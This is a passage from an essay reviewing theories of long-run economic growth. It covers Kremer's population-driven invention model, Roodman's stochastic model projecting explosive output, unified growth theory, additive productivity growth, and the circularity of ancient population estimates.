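2. In a Malthusian economy, population rises until output per person is back at subsistence. A × p^(α−1) is then constant, which means that population grows at 1/(1−α) times the growth rate of technology. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology feeds 3% more people.
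3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology grows at a rate of g × p, where g measures how inventive an average person is.
4. Putting the second and third steps together, population grows at a rate of g × p / (1−α).

The growth rate of population is thus proportional to population itself, which is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1. A larger number of people and the spread of ideas are enough to produce this result in Kremer's model, which doesn't need to assume that people become cleverer in larger groups.

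Kremer tested the prediction with population estimates going back a million years. If the growth rate is proportional to population, the ratio of the two should stay about the same. The last column of the table shows this ratio, calculated from Kremer's figures. Each growth rate covers the period up to the next date in his series, which often comes before the date in the table's next row.

| Date | Population (millions) | Growth (% a year) | Growth per billion people |
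|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.005 | 1.1 |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.034 | 6.7 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.14 | 2.8 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.7 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.6 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

The prediction fits the period from 1400 to 1980 well. Population rose almost thirteenfold, yet the ratio of its growth rate to its size stayed between about 0.3 and 0.7, except in the first half of the seventeenth century, when war in Europe and the collapse of the Ming dynasty stopped growth. The prediction fits the early farming era poorly. Between 5000 BCE and 1 CE, population rose 34-fold while its growth rate less than doubled, so size seems to have mattered little. Either the theory or the estimates may be at fault, and Ben Garfinkel has questioned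 whether the early figures are reliable enough for this kind of test.

Kremer's theory does not imply that populous countries should grow faster than small ones. He points out that Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but can use inventions from everywhere. He also does not think that the low research output of poor, crowded countries refutes the theory. If people invent more when they are richer, a baby boom that lowers incomes could slow invention. But over most of history, population grew because technology had improved, so income per person stayed roughly level. Inventiveness per person would therefore have stayed level too, and total invention would have risen with population.

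The economist Charles Jones raised a harder objection to Kremer's simple model, in which a given population always improves technology by the same percentage. Jones saw no reason for this and thought each further percentage gain would probably require more work. Kremer therefore tried an extreme case, in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The population growth rate then rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population instead of in proportion to it. Growth still accelerates, because better technology leads to more inventors, and their numbers outweigh the growing difficulty of each percentage gain.

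This reply works only while better technology leads to more people. If population grows at a steady rate for some other reason, technological progress is also steady in Jones's version. Kremer knew that population growth had stopped accelerating, and he showed that an extended version of his model can produce both the long acceleration and its end. In that version, population takes time to respond to new technology, so incomes slowly rise above subsistence. Once people are rich enough, they have fewer children, and population growth eventually falls.

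### Five populations cut off by the sea

The world as a whole has only one growth history, so Kremer looked for places that had developed separately. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* calls the end of the last ice age a natural experiment. Rising seas flooded the land bridges that had connected the Old World with the Americas, and Australia with Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. The separated populations started with similar stone-age technology but very different numbers of people, and for some ten thousand years they had little or no chance to learn from one another.

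If population drives invention, the largest group should have advanced furthest. By the time Europeans arrived, the regions ranked as Kremer expected. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their farming and cities. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, the Tasmanians had a simpler set of tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer also found that places with larger initial populations later reached higher population densities. Density matters because a region could have more people just by being bigger, without being more productive.

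The result is hard to explain if technology advances at the same pace everywhere regardless of population. But with only five cases, we can't separate the effect of population from the effects of other factors that vary with it. The larger land masses also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and geography affected how easily ideas could spread. Jared Diamond has argued that Africa's mainly north–south orientation created ecological barriers to the spread of new crops and methods.

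Roodman considered testing the theory by fitting growth curves to each region separately, but decided against it. Eurasia dominates the world total throughout, so fitting it separately would add little independent evidence, and he judged the series for the Americas before 1500 too short and uncertain to model.

### Roodman's model of chance and acceleration

Roodman moved the question from population to GWP, which he considers a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate. His paper dates from 2020, although it appeared on arXiv only in May 2026. Its equation is, informally,

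Growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y is GWP. The constant δ stands for influences that do not depend on the size of the economy, such as the loss of old knowledge. The shocks stand for events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions.

Because growth depends on the economy's size, a shock that changes output, such as a plague or an early invention, also changes later growth in the same direction. Roodman imagines one history in which someone invents the wheel a thousand years sooner and another in which nobody ever does. Kremer's statistical method treats each error as a separate disturbance that does not affect later growth within the same interval. Roodman borrowed mathematics from the pricing of financial options, which lets a shock at any moment affect the growth that follows, however far apart the observations are.

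Roodman compared the two methods on simulated histories for which he knew the true B. Kremer's estimates of B were spread nearly three times as widely as Roodman's. But to keep his equation solvable, Roodman had to link the size of the shocks to the other terms by a fixed formula, and he warns that this could make the role of chance look larger or smaller than it was.

Using GWP data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of GWP multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. His estimate of the constant δ is indistinguishable from zero.

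Roodman used the model to simulate 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE. Outcomes vary widely even in a smaller set of twenty, where one history reaches infinite output before 3000 BCE and others have not reached it by 5000 CE. Actual gross world product (GWP) mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When the simulations start from actual GWP in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The estimated chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

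That tiny number measures how firmly the equation leads to infinity. Nearly all the uncertainty is about whether the equation will continue to hold, which the number doesn't measure.

The date also depends on faster growth than the world actually has. GWP doubled about 15.5 times between 10,000 BCE and 2019, which, according to the fitted equation, should have raised the growth rate from 0.02% a year to about 7%. Actual growth averaged 3.7% between 2000 and 2019, and Roodman's model has tended to predict too much growth since 1960. Putting the actual rate and a B of 0.55 into the rule for years until infinity gives a date in the late 2060s, about two decades later than his median.

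### How the results change with the data

Roodman repeated the estimate with different series. In some, he lowered or raised the older GWP figures according to how uncertain they were, changing the oldest by a factor of 2.7 and recent ones by almost nothing.

| Data | Scale effect B | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
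| The same, but every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| GWP since 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| GWP since 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series with older figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred series with older figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | 0.56 | 2175 |
| World output per person since 10,000 BCE | 1.70 | 2028 |
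| French output per person since 10,000 BCE | 0.95 | 2065 |

Errors in the ancient data matter less than one might expect, as long as they all run in the same direction. Switching to De Long's GWP series also has a modest effect. When both series end in 2000, the median year is 2022, which has already passed, with De Long's data and 2031 with Roodman's.

Changing how often the years after 1950 are sampled moves the date much further, by 26 years in the series that begins in 10,000 BCE. Roodman prefers one observation every ten years because recessions and recoveries make annual growth swing back toward its trend. His model doesn't account for such swings, so in annual data they would show up as a weaker scale effect. This argument is reasonable, but he calls his preference mild, and annual data also give more weight to the recent decades of steady growth.

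With the million-year series, the estimated chance that output never takes off, starting from 1 million BCE, is 98%, and in one set of 99 simulated histories, output decays in 98. Since output did take off, either humanity was extraordinarily lucky or the model is missing something. Roodman allows for both, noting that only a species that had taken off could ask how likely that was. He also doubts that the same equation should apply before and after language evolved, which is one reason he prefers to begin in 10,000 BCE.

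For population alone, the scale effect is almost the same as for GWP, but the median predicted year of explosion moves to 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. Roodman thinks the fall in birth rates probably explains the delay. His B of 0.56 is about half the 1.03 that Kremer got from population data. Part of the difference may come from the extra decades of slowing growth in Roodman's series.

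The model fits output per person poorly. When Roodman starts it from incomes in 10,000 BCE, the median simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE, both for the world and for France. Actual incomes stayed near subsistence for thousands of years and then rose quickly, a pattern that is hard to produce with a one-variable equation. Modeling a Malthusian economy requires at least two variables, one for technology and one for population. The equation fits total output better, which mostly followed population until 1820.

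Even for GWP, which the model fits well overall, the errors follow a pattern. If the model were right, actual output should fall above and below the predicted median more or less at random. Roodman tested this by fitting the model only to data before each date and then predicting the next observation. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predicted distribution. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, so the industrial revolution was more than an ordinary fluctuation around a smooth trend.

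Roodman's statistical test against exponential growth has a similar limit. It decisively rejects a single typical growth rate for the last 12,000 years, but nobody in this debate defends that view. The test was not designed to compare continuous acceleration with Hanson's sequence of eras or with a single rise. A positive B shows that growth has been faster when the economy was larger, which is consistent with all three accounts.

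### Why steady growth has to be assumed

Roodman defends the equation, despite its infinity in the 2040s, by arguing that it comes from standard growth theory with one restriction removed. In the 1950s, the economist Robert Solow described output as the product of labour, capital and technology. People reinvest part of the output in more capital, but Solow assumed that labour and technology grow at constant rates, without explaining those rates within the model. This assumption is why the economy in his model settles into constant growth.

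Roodman gives a simple example in which output is also invested in technology. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, every input increases by the amount of output, so in the first generation all four inputs double. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units.

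| Generation | Each input | Output | Output if technology stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

Without technical progress, output doubles every generation, which is exponential growth. When people also reinvest in technology, it grows 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold.

In the fuller mathematical version, Roodman finds that constant growth is almost impossible once every input depends on output. The economy either decays or explodes, and tiny differences in starting values can decide which. In one pair of simulations, he started capital, skills and technology at 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other, with population at 1 in both. The first economy stagnated for millennia before taking off around 1800, while the second never took off.

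The result holds even if ideas get much harder to find. Using American data for 1930–2015, Roodman estimates that each doubling of technology cuts the gain from a given research budget to about one-eighth of its previous level. In his model with fixed natural resources, the economy can still explode unless each doubling cuts that gain to less than 1/512. This is because a larger economy can spend more on research and on everything else that research needs.

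All of this assumes that more output leads to more of every input, including people. Roodman defends the assumption for the very long run, in which food, medicine and wealth clearly did affect how many people lived. The assumption is much weaker for a world in which richer families have fewer children. His model allows for this, but only by making the same spending produce somewhat fewer people as technology improves, at a rate he calls arbitrary. It doesn't let population stop growing while output keeps rising.

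The usual explanation for steady growth is also incomplete. Roodman regards population growth as the most plausible ultimate source of a constant rate, as Jones has proposed. Yet American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth of output per person hardly changed. Until someone explains this as simply as nonrival ideas explain the acceleration, Roodman thinks it is hard to rule out that two centuries of steady growth were a pause in the acceleration. This argument puts much of the burden of proof on those who expect steady growth to continue, but two hundred years of steady growth in the best-documented economy are also evidence, even if the theory behind them is imperfect.

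### What the infinity might mean

Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047 or at any other time. He follows the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who treat an infinity in a model as a sign that the model is leaving the range in which it works. At that point, some factor that was previously too small to matter becomes decisive.

The first of Roodman's three candidates is delay. Inventions take time to build and adopt, but the equation assumes that every improvement spreads instantly and immediately produces others. This delay may matter little when growth is 1% a year, but it would matter a great deal at 1% an hour. With delays, output could not become infinite, but it could still become enormous. Roodman considers AI the most plausible way this could happen, since machines able to plan and act as well as people would open up new kinds of production.

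Second, the model assumes that people reinvest according to fixed rules, whatever happens around them. They would presumably save, work and invest differently if the economy were growing by 50% a year or approaching collapse, so the model is least reliable in the conditions it predicts.

The third is nature. Roodman added a stock of natural resources that replenishes itself by 0.1% a year and shrinks as output rises. At first the slow build-up of resources helps, and the economy takes off about a thousand years earlier than in the version with fixed resources. Rapid growth then uses up the stock far faster than it replenishes itself, and output falls to almost nothing.

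Roodman hopes this collapse is unrealistic, especially because nobody in the simulation reacts to the shortage. He chose the simulation's numbers for illustration, so it does not estimate the chance of collapse. But it shows that the same feedback can produce thousands of years of acceleration and then a crash, without output ever becoming infinite. This answers the objection that the theory of accelerating growth must be false because it leads to infinite output, which is impossible.

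Roodman therefore puts more weight on the instability than on the date. If growth depends on the economy's size, small changes can build on themselves in either direction, and the world economy could grow far faster than it does now or shrink drastically. He thinks both outcomes are more likely than one would guess from the steady growth of the past two centuries.

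## The view that the modern rise in growth happened once

Many growth economists think the world moved from one lasting state, stagnation, to another, sustained growth. During stagnation, almost all extra output went into feeding more people, whereas under sustained growth most of it raises income per person. Growth had to speed up while countries made this transition, but the acceleration should end once they all have. This account does not imply a third state with still faster growth.

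The best evidence for this view is that American output per person has grown steadily, at about 1.7% a year, since 1820. If a larger economy always grew faster, two centuries of expansion at the technological frontier should have raised that rate. The rise in world growth until the 1960s came largely from poorer countries catching up.

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel concluded that a one-off transition is "at least as consistent with the evidence" as a long trend in which the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy. One commenter replied that a smooth, noisy rise is a simpler hypothesis than a few sudden jumps, and that a model with separate periods of constant growth fits the data after 1500 very badly.

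The second objection is a good argument against a sudden jump. Total output in Western Europe grew by 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1700 and by 0.6% between 1700 and 1820, so growth was rising long before factories were common. A theory of a single transition therefore has to account for a change that took centuries. The leading theories do, but a change that slow is hard to distinguish from continuous acceleration while it is still happening.

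### Fewer children and more schooling

The best-known model of this kind is in Galor and Weil's *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1997), which the American Economic Review published in 2000. It belongs to unified growth theory, the attempt to derive stagnation, take-off and modern growth from one set of assumptions. Its central idea, which Galor and Weil took from the economist Theodore Schultz, is that rapid technical change makes schooling worthwhile. Children can learn what they need by watching their parents if farming methods stay the same for generations. When methods keep changing, the parents' knowledge goes out of date, and children who can work out how to use a new method earn more.

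Each parent in the model divides a fixed amount of time between work and children. Raising a child takes some of this time, and schooling the child takes more. Parents care about their own consumption and about their children's combined earnings, so they can have many unschooled children or fewer schooled ones. A family comfortably above subsistence spends a constant share of its time on children, which gives

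Children per parent = share of time spent on children / (time to raise one child + time to school one child)

Suppose parents spend 20% of their time on children and each unschooled child takes 10%. Every parent then has two children. Each child in the model has only one parent, so the population doubles every generation. If schooling each child takes another 10% of a parent's time, every parent has one child and the population stays level.

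Poorer families have to work most of the time just to eat. When their income rises, they use the time this frees to raise more children, as Malthus described.

The model also assumes that technology improves faster when there are more people and when they have more education. While the population is small, technology improves too slowly for schooling to be worthwhile. Parents choose none, and better methods increase the population while income per person stays near subsistence. As the population grows, technology improves faster. After perhaps thousands of years, it changes fast enough for parents to begin schooling their children. Educated children grow up to invent more, which makes schooling more valuable to the next generation.

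Faster technological progress raises incomes, which lets parents afford more children, but it also raises the value of schooling, which encourages them to have fewer and teach each one more. At first the income effect is stronger, so population and income per person both grow faster. Galor and Weil call this intermediate phase the Post-Malthusian regime. Later the schooling effect becomes stronger, and population growth falls. It then no longer absorbs the gains from better technology, so income per person can rise far above subsistence.

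This process can start without a war, reform or lucky invention. At moderate population sizes, the model economy can settle into either slow progress without schooling or fast progress with a lot of schooling, and an economy already in the slow state stays there. Above a certain population size, the slow state no longer exists and the economy must move to the fast one. Stagnation can therefore look permanent for millennia and then end because of causes that were present throughout.

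English records fit this order of events. People born in 1801–05 had an average of 2.3 years of schooling, those born in 1852–56 had 5.2, and those born in 1897–1906 had 9.1. Birth rates in England and Wales peaked in 1871. In England, annual births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell from about 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Across Western Europe, population growth accounted for two-thirds of output growth between 1500 and 1820, 40% between 1820 and 1870, and 20% between 1929 and 1990.

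The order of events doesn't prove that schooling caused the fall in births. Other economists have pointed to women's rising wages, which increase the income they give up to spend time on children, or to changes in how much parents and children give each other over a lifetime. *Fertility and Growth* (Galor, 2012) later examined the evidence for several such possible causes. The schooling explanation fits France poorly, because the French birth rate began to fall in the late eighteenth century, before the country had industrialized.

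The model is also closer to continuous acceleration than its three regimes suggest. Its technology improves faster in a larger population, as in Kremer's theory, even after the transition. If population kept growing, the growth rate would keep rising. It levels off only if population does, or if extra people eventually make little difference to the pace of invention. Galor and Weil's reason why acceleration should stop therefore depends on what happens to the number of people producing ideas.

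### From land to factories

Gary Hansen, who is not the Robin Hanson of the growth modes, and Edward Prescott explain the change without schooling or family decisions. Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, assume that there are two ways to produce the same goods. Farms need land, workers and capital, while factories need only workers and capital:

Farm output = farm productivity × capital^0.1 × labour^0.6 × land^0.3

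Factory output = factory productivity × capital^0.4 × labour^0.6

If capital and labour both double, factory output doubles, but farm output rises by only 62% because the amount of land stays the same. A growing population therefore holds down income per person on farms but not in factories.

At first, factories are too unproductive to be profitable, so everyone farms. Farming improves slowly, population grows to match, and wages and the return on capital stay level. Because these two prices determine how productive a factory must be to cover its costs, the required productivity stays level too. Factory productivity keeps rising, so opening a factory eventually becomes profitable. Hansen and Prescott therefore call the transition "inevitable", as long as nothing stops people from adopting the new technology.

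"Malthus to Solow" uses a model that moves in steps of 35 years, with numbers chosen to match English history before 1800 and rich countries after 1945. In the model, farm productivity grows by about 0.09% a year, enough for the population to grow by 0.3% a year. Factory productivity grows by 1.2% a year, and together with the extra capital people accumulate, this raises income per person by about 2% a year. After the first factory opens, farms' share of workers and capital falls below 1% in three steps, or about a century. Land also becomes less important, as it did in the United States, where the value of farmland fell from 88% of a year's output in 1870 to 9% in 1990.

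English wages before 1800 also fit this view. Building workers earned the same real wage in 1264 as they did on average in 1750–1800. Between 1410 and 1510, after the plague, the population was about a third below its trend and wages were more than 50% above their normal level. From 1780 to 1989, by contrast, British output per hour rose 22-fold while the population grew fivefold.

But the acceleration comes from the assumptions. Factory productivity is assumed to improve by 1.2% a year even before any factories exist, which implies that factories would have been about 150,000 times less productive a thousand years before the first one opened than when it opened. Roodman objected that Hanson's industrial sector must have existed invisibly among our distant ancestors, and the same objection applies here. This model shows that one switch can produce both stagnation and steady growth, but it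 doesn't explain why a faster-improving technology existed. It also doesn't rule out a third technology, which anyone could add to the equations in the same way.

Hansen and Prescott also don't explain why birth rates fell. They assume, based on historical data, that population growth rises until living standards have doubled, then falls, reaching zero when people are 18 times richer than at the start.

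Not all of these models make the change inevitable. Roodman notes that in one by Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Robert Tamura (1990), an economy can settle at either a low or a high income, which leaves a role for luck. If a lucky event moved the world from low to high income, we shouldn't expect the timing to follow a schedule.

Charles Jones went furthest in comparing such a model with history. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001), he fitted a model with both invention and family decisions to population and income since 25,000 BCE. In the model, growth rises because more people produce more ideas, which allow the population to grow further, and because better institutions give inventors a larger share of what their ideas are worth. The improvement in institutions mattered more for the change to modern growth in his simulations. But no records of inventors' share exist for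 most of those 27,000 years, so this result depends on the values that make the model fit the other data. If it is right, part of the modern rise came from a change in rules that has an upper limit, because inventors' share can't exceed 100%.

### Why it began in Britain

These models describe economies in general, and most do little to explain why growth took off in Britain around 1800. Historians have proposed more specific causes, which also help in judging whether something similar could happen again.

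In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), Robert Allen argues that British wages were unusually high and British coal unusually cheap, so it was worth developing machines there that replaced workers with fuel and equipment. The spinning jenny, which let one person spin many threads at once, saved enough in wages to pay for itself in England but would have saved much less in France or India. Early steam engines burned so much coal that they were rarely profitable far from a mine. Engineers later cut the fuel needed for the same work by more than 90%, which made the engines worth buying in countries with lower wages and more expensive coal.

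Other historians dispute that wages were high. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019), collected records of what hand spinners earned and found that most of these women and children were paid very little. If so, high wages are a weak explanation for why spinning was mechanized, although cheap coal could still explain the steam engine.

Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, attributes the rise in growth mainly to people learning why techniques work, not just how to use them. Before the eighteenth century, people often found a good technique without understanding it. They could not easily tell which changes would improve it, so progress tended to run out. Science and craft then began to support each other. Better explanations helped people improve their techniques, and new instruments and machines gave scientists more to explain.

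In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Mokyr traces this change to scholars who wrote to one another across Europe, criticized each other openly and believed that knowledge could improve human life. Europe's political divisions helped, because a thinker banned by one ruler could move to another's territory. This account explains better than Allen's why growth continued after the first wave of inventions. But beliefs are harder to measure than coal prices, and it is difficult to show that they preceded prosperity and caused it.

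E. A. Wrigley argued in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010) that land had limited growth in earlier economies. He called these economies "organic" because nearly all their heat, power and raw materials came from plants. Land had to provide food for people, fodder for horses, wood for fuel and fibre for clothes, so growing more of one left less land for the others. Coal removed this limit because it held energy that plants had stored from sunlight over millions of years. By 1850, replacing England's coal with firewood would have required more land than the whole country had. The Dutch Republic had grown rich earlier on trade, peat and wind, but its growth slowed, which suggested to Wrigley that commerce alone was not enough to sustain growth.

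Some of the changes in these explanations cannot happen again. An economy that has stopped depending on the yearly growth of plants, and has cut farming from most of the workforce to a few percent, cannot make those changes again. Births per woman cannot fall again from five or six to about two. Average schooling can still rise, but another fourfold increase, like the one in nineteenth-century England, would take up most of a working life. British prices in 1750 were also specific to that place and time.

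Other parts of these explanations are more general. Expensive labour still gives firms a reason to develop machines that save it, and a new way to investigate nature could speed up discovery again. In its general form, Wrigley's argument is that growth speeds up when people remove the scarcity that has been holding it back. Land was once the scarce input, and in modern economies human labour may be. The historical causes therefore show that this transition is over, but they are weaker evidence that no different one can follow.

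### Slower growth as countries catch up

If the rise in growth was a single transition, the forecast is undramatic. Robert Lucas derived it from a small simulation in *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century* (2000). Every country starts out poor and stagnant in 1800. One begins to grow by 2% a year, and others join at random dates. Latecomers grow faster the further behind they are, and slow to 2% as they catch up.

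World growth in this simulation rises for more than a century as more countries start growing, then falls as most of them finish catching up with the leader, whose own growth rate never rises. Lucas thus reproduces the rise in world growth, including its twentieth-century peak, without any link between growth and the size of the world economy.

Roodman's conventional expectation of 2.5% a year or less rests on the United Nations' high population projection. If population has stopped growing by 2100, as the UN's central projection implies, growth would be only the frontier rate of 1.7%. At 2.5% a year, the world economy would be about six times as large in 2100 as in 2026, compared with about three and a half times as large at 1.7%.

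Both figures depend on an assumed growth rate of 1.7%, just as Lucas assumes that his leading economy grows at 2%. Two centuries of American data support the assumption, but the number of inventors was also growing during that time.

Women in most rich countries already have fewer than two children on average. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones asks what standard growth models imply if birth rates fall that low worldwide and the population shrinks. If people are the source of ideas, fewer people produce fewer ideas, and living standards level off while the population slowly disappears.

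Income per person can level off even if invention never quite stops. Suppose income per person grows by 1.7% a year and this rate falls in proportion to population. If population shrinks by 1% a year, next year's growth is 1.683%, then 1.666%, and so on. Total future growth is then finite, and incomes approach 5.5 times today's level. The limit is much lower if ideas also become harder to find. The last column of the table uses Roodman's estimate that each doubling of technology cuts the gain from the same research effort to an eighth of what it was, and assumes that income rises in step with technology.

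| Yearly fall in population | Final income per person (today = 1), ideas equally easy to find | Final income per person (today = 1), ideas harder to find |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 900 | 2.8 |
| 0.5% | 30 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 5.5 | 1.8 |

With ideas getting harder to find at that rate, people would never become even three times as rich as they are now. Jones adds that if a society waits too long to adopt policies that raise its birth rate, it can remain trapped in decline. The world's population will probably keep growing for another half-century or more, and a larger share of people could go into research for a time. But if this reasoning holds, economies don't naturally settle into steady growth any more than they did into acceleration, and the 1.7% rate could be temporary.

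### Does productivity grow by addition?

Another group of economists doubts that growth was ever steady in percentage terms. They study total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Economists usually assume that TFP grows by a roughly constant percentage, but Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that it rises by a roughly constant amount.

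Each year since 1947, American TFP has risen by about 2.5% of its 1947 level. That was growth of 2.5% at first, but by 1987 TFP had doubled, so the same increase was growth of only 1.25%, and by 2007 it was 1%. Philippon argues that this slowdown in productivity growth, which has long puzzled economists, needs no explanation, because a fixed addition to a growing total is a shrinking percentage of it.

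Exponential growth requires existing ideas to lead to new ones, so that a society with twice the knowledge makes twice as many discoveries. Philippon finds this implausible and asks what would have happened if the United States had adopted electricity twenty years earlier. Output per hour today would be twice as high under exponential growth, because the early gain would have kept multiplying, but about 15% higher under additive growth.

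Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested the two patterns on American data from 1890 to 2022. They used each model to forecast TFP ten years ahead, updating its trend as new data arrived, and compared the forecasts with what happened. The additive model's average squared error was less than half that of the exponential one. They initially gave the exponential model a 90% chance of being the better one, but by the end of the sample nearly all the weight had moved to the additive model.

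This conclusion required a long run of data. Until the 1960s the evidence favoured neither side, partly because productivity growth sped up in the 1930s. Robert Solow, whose work made exponential growth the standard assumption, had data only for 1909 to 1949, and Jones and colleagues find that those data could not have shown which side was right.

The additive model also forecast better in nearly all of the 23 countries they examined. They name Ireland as the exception, but their table of forecast errors shows Greece instead. Productivity rose in almost a straight line even in Taiwan and South Korea during their years of "miracle growth". The result for China is unclear. They acknowledge that a gentler curve than the standard exponential might fit as well as a straight line. There is therefore strong evidence that productivity has not grown by a constant percentage since the Second World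 War, but weaker evidence that it has grown by exactly constant amounts.

Output per hour still curves upward under additive growth, because people invest in more capital as productivity rises. Its percentage growth rate is about one and a half times that of TFP, but also declines over time. If TFP keeps rising by the same amount each year as it does now, its growth rate falls to about 0.5% a year by 2100, and that of output per hour falls to about 0.8%. World growth would then be well below even the conventional forecast.

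Over a longer period, however, the yearly additions have grown. Philippon used British data before 1930 and American data afterwards to follow the most productive economy since 1550. He found no growth until about 1650 and three breaks since then, each with a much larger yearly addition than before. The table's last column is calculated from his figures.

| Period | Yearly addition to TFP (1930 = 100) | TFP growth at the start (% a year) | TFP growth at the end (% a year) |
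|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.105 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| 1830–1930 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| 1930–2020 | 4.18 | 4.4 | 0.9 |

Philippon associates the breaks with technologies that change many industries at once. The last break followed the spread of electricity and the internal combustion engine, several decades after their invention. In Philippon's account, productivity grows by addition within each period, so its percentage growth rate gradually falls, but each new period starts with faster growth than the one before. This repeated acceleration is closer to Hanson's eras than to a single transition.

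The sizes of these jumps are uncertain. Philippon has no direct measure of productivity before 1890, so he estimates it from British output per person, using what he calls "heroic assumptions" about hours worked and capital. People probably began working longer hours after 1650, which would make the first break look larger than it was. However, new estimates of English productivity also place the start of growth in the seventeenth century. The ninefold jump in 1930 coincides with his change from British to American data. In the American data alone, Jones and colleagues estimate that the yearly addition to TFP rose three- to fourfold, from about 0.02 to 0.07 (with TFP in 1890 set at 1).

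Philippon puts the chance of a new break at 1% a year or less. At 1%, the chance of at least one break between now and 2100 is about 52%. The three breaks in the 470 years he studied suggest a rate closer to 0.6%, which would make that chance 38%. A break like that of 1930 would raise TFP growth from 0.9% to 4.4% a year and growth of output per hour to perhaps 6 or 7%. That would be faster than any sustained growth the leading economies have had, but far below the 30% a year that Davidson calls explosive. The growth rate would also start to decline again immediately after the break.

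## Whether the data before 1800 can tell these views apart

On all three views, growth is faster now than in the distant past, but they imply different paths in between. The record from 10,000 BCE to 1800 should therefore be the best place to test them.

### What each view predicts

Hanson's eras imply that world output grew at a steady rate for most of the farming age. In his four-term sum, that rate is about 0.08% a year from around 4700 BCE to about 1730, when a faster mode takes over.

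If the growth rate depends on the economy's size, it should have climbed throughout the period before 1800. Gross world product (GWP) rose about 200-fold between 5000 BCE and 1700. Roodman estimates a scale effect B of 0.55, at which that increase would raise the growth rate about 18-fold.

Economists who see a single transition disagree about what came before it. In Hansen and Prescott's model, population grows at a constant rate until factories appear. In Galor and Weil's, growth rises slowly for thousands of years before parents start schooling their children. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the evidence in 2020, thinks the most likely alternative to continuous acceleration is that growth within each era followed no clear pattern but stayed below a rough ceiling.

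Once farming is established, Hanson's account and Hansen and Prescott's predict the same flat line. Figures for 5000 BCE to 1700 could therefore be evidence for or against continuous acceleration, but they can't distinguish these two accounts. Before 1800, the two differ over the arrival of farming, which Hanson regards as an earlier jump of the same kind as industry.

Even a constant growth rate is hard to identify in the early data. Hansen and Prescott cite Kremer's population figures as support for a small, roughly constant growth rate since 4000 BCE, although Kremer used the same figures to argue for acceleration. *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017) quotes their claim and objects that the growth rate also stays small for a very long time when growth is hyperbolic. Choosing between the two readings requires estimates of ancient populations good enough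 to show whether a rate of less than 0.1% a year was rising.

### How the compilers' assumptions got into the figures

Such estimates don't exist. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. Those figures cover most of the early farming era, where Kremer's theory fits worst. Because they are so speculative, the theory's fit to them, whether good or poor, is weak evidence about whether it is right.

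The figure for 1 CE has a worse problem. McEvedy and Jones, whose atlas is the main source for every series in this debate, preferred a world total for 1 CE that was 100 million below their total for 1000 CE because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought described human population growth (Guinnane 2021, *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*). Using their figures to test whether early growth was exponential is therefore partly circular.

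They show the same habits in their figures for individual countries. They give 35% of countries the same percentage growth between the years 1 and 1000. Their estimates for Burma go back to 400 BCE, but the evidence they cite is a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses that began in 1871. Guinnane also finds that they often estimated how many people an economy of a given kind could support and reported that number as its population, so economists who use these figures to measure economic progress are reasoning in a circle.

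The other series provide little independent evidence. De Long followed Kremer in using McEvedy and Jones for the years since 10,000 BCE, and Hanson took those figures from De Long. Maddison changed 23% of their country estimates for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500, but otherwise mostly kept them. Models fitted to these different series therefore rely largely on the same book for the ancient world, so agreement between their results for that period adds little support.

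### Garfinkel's regression and the value of B

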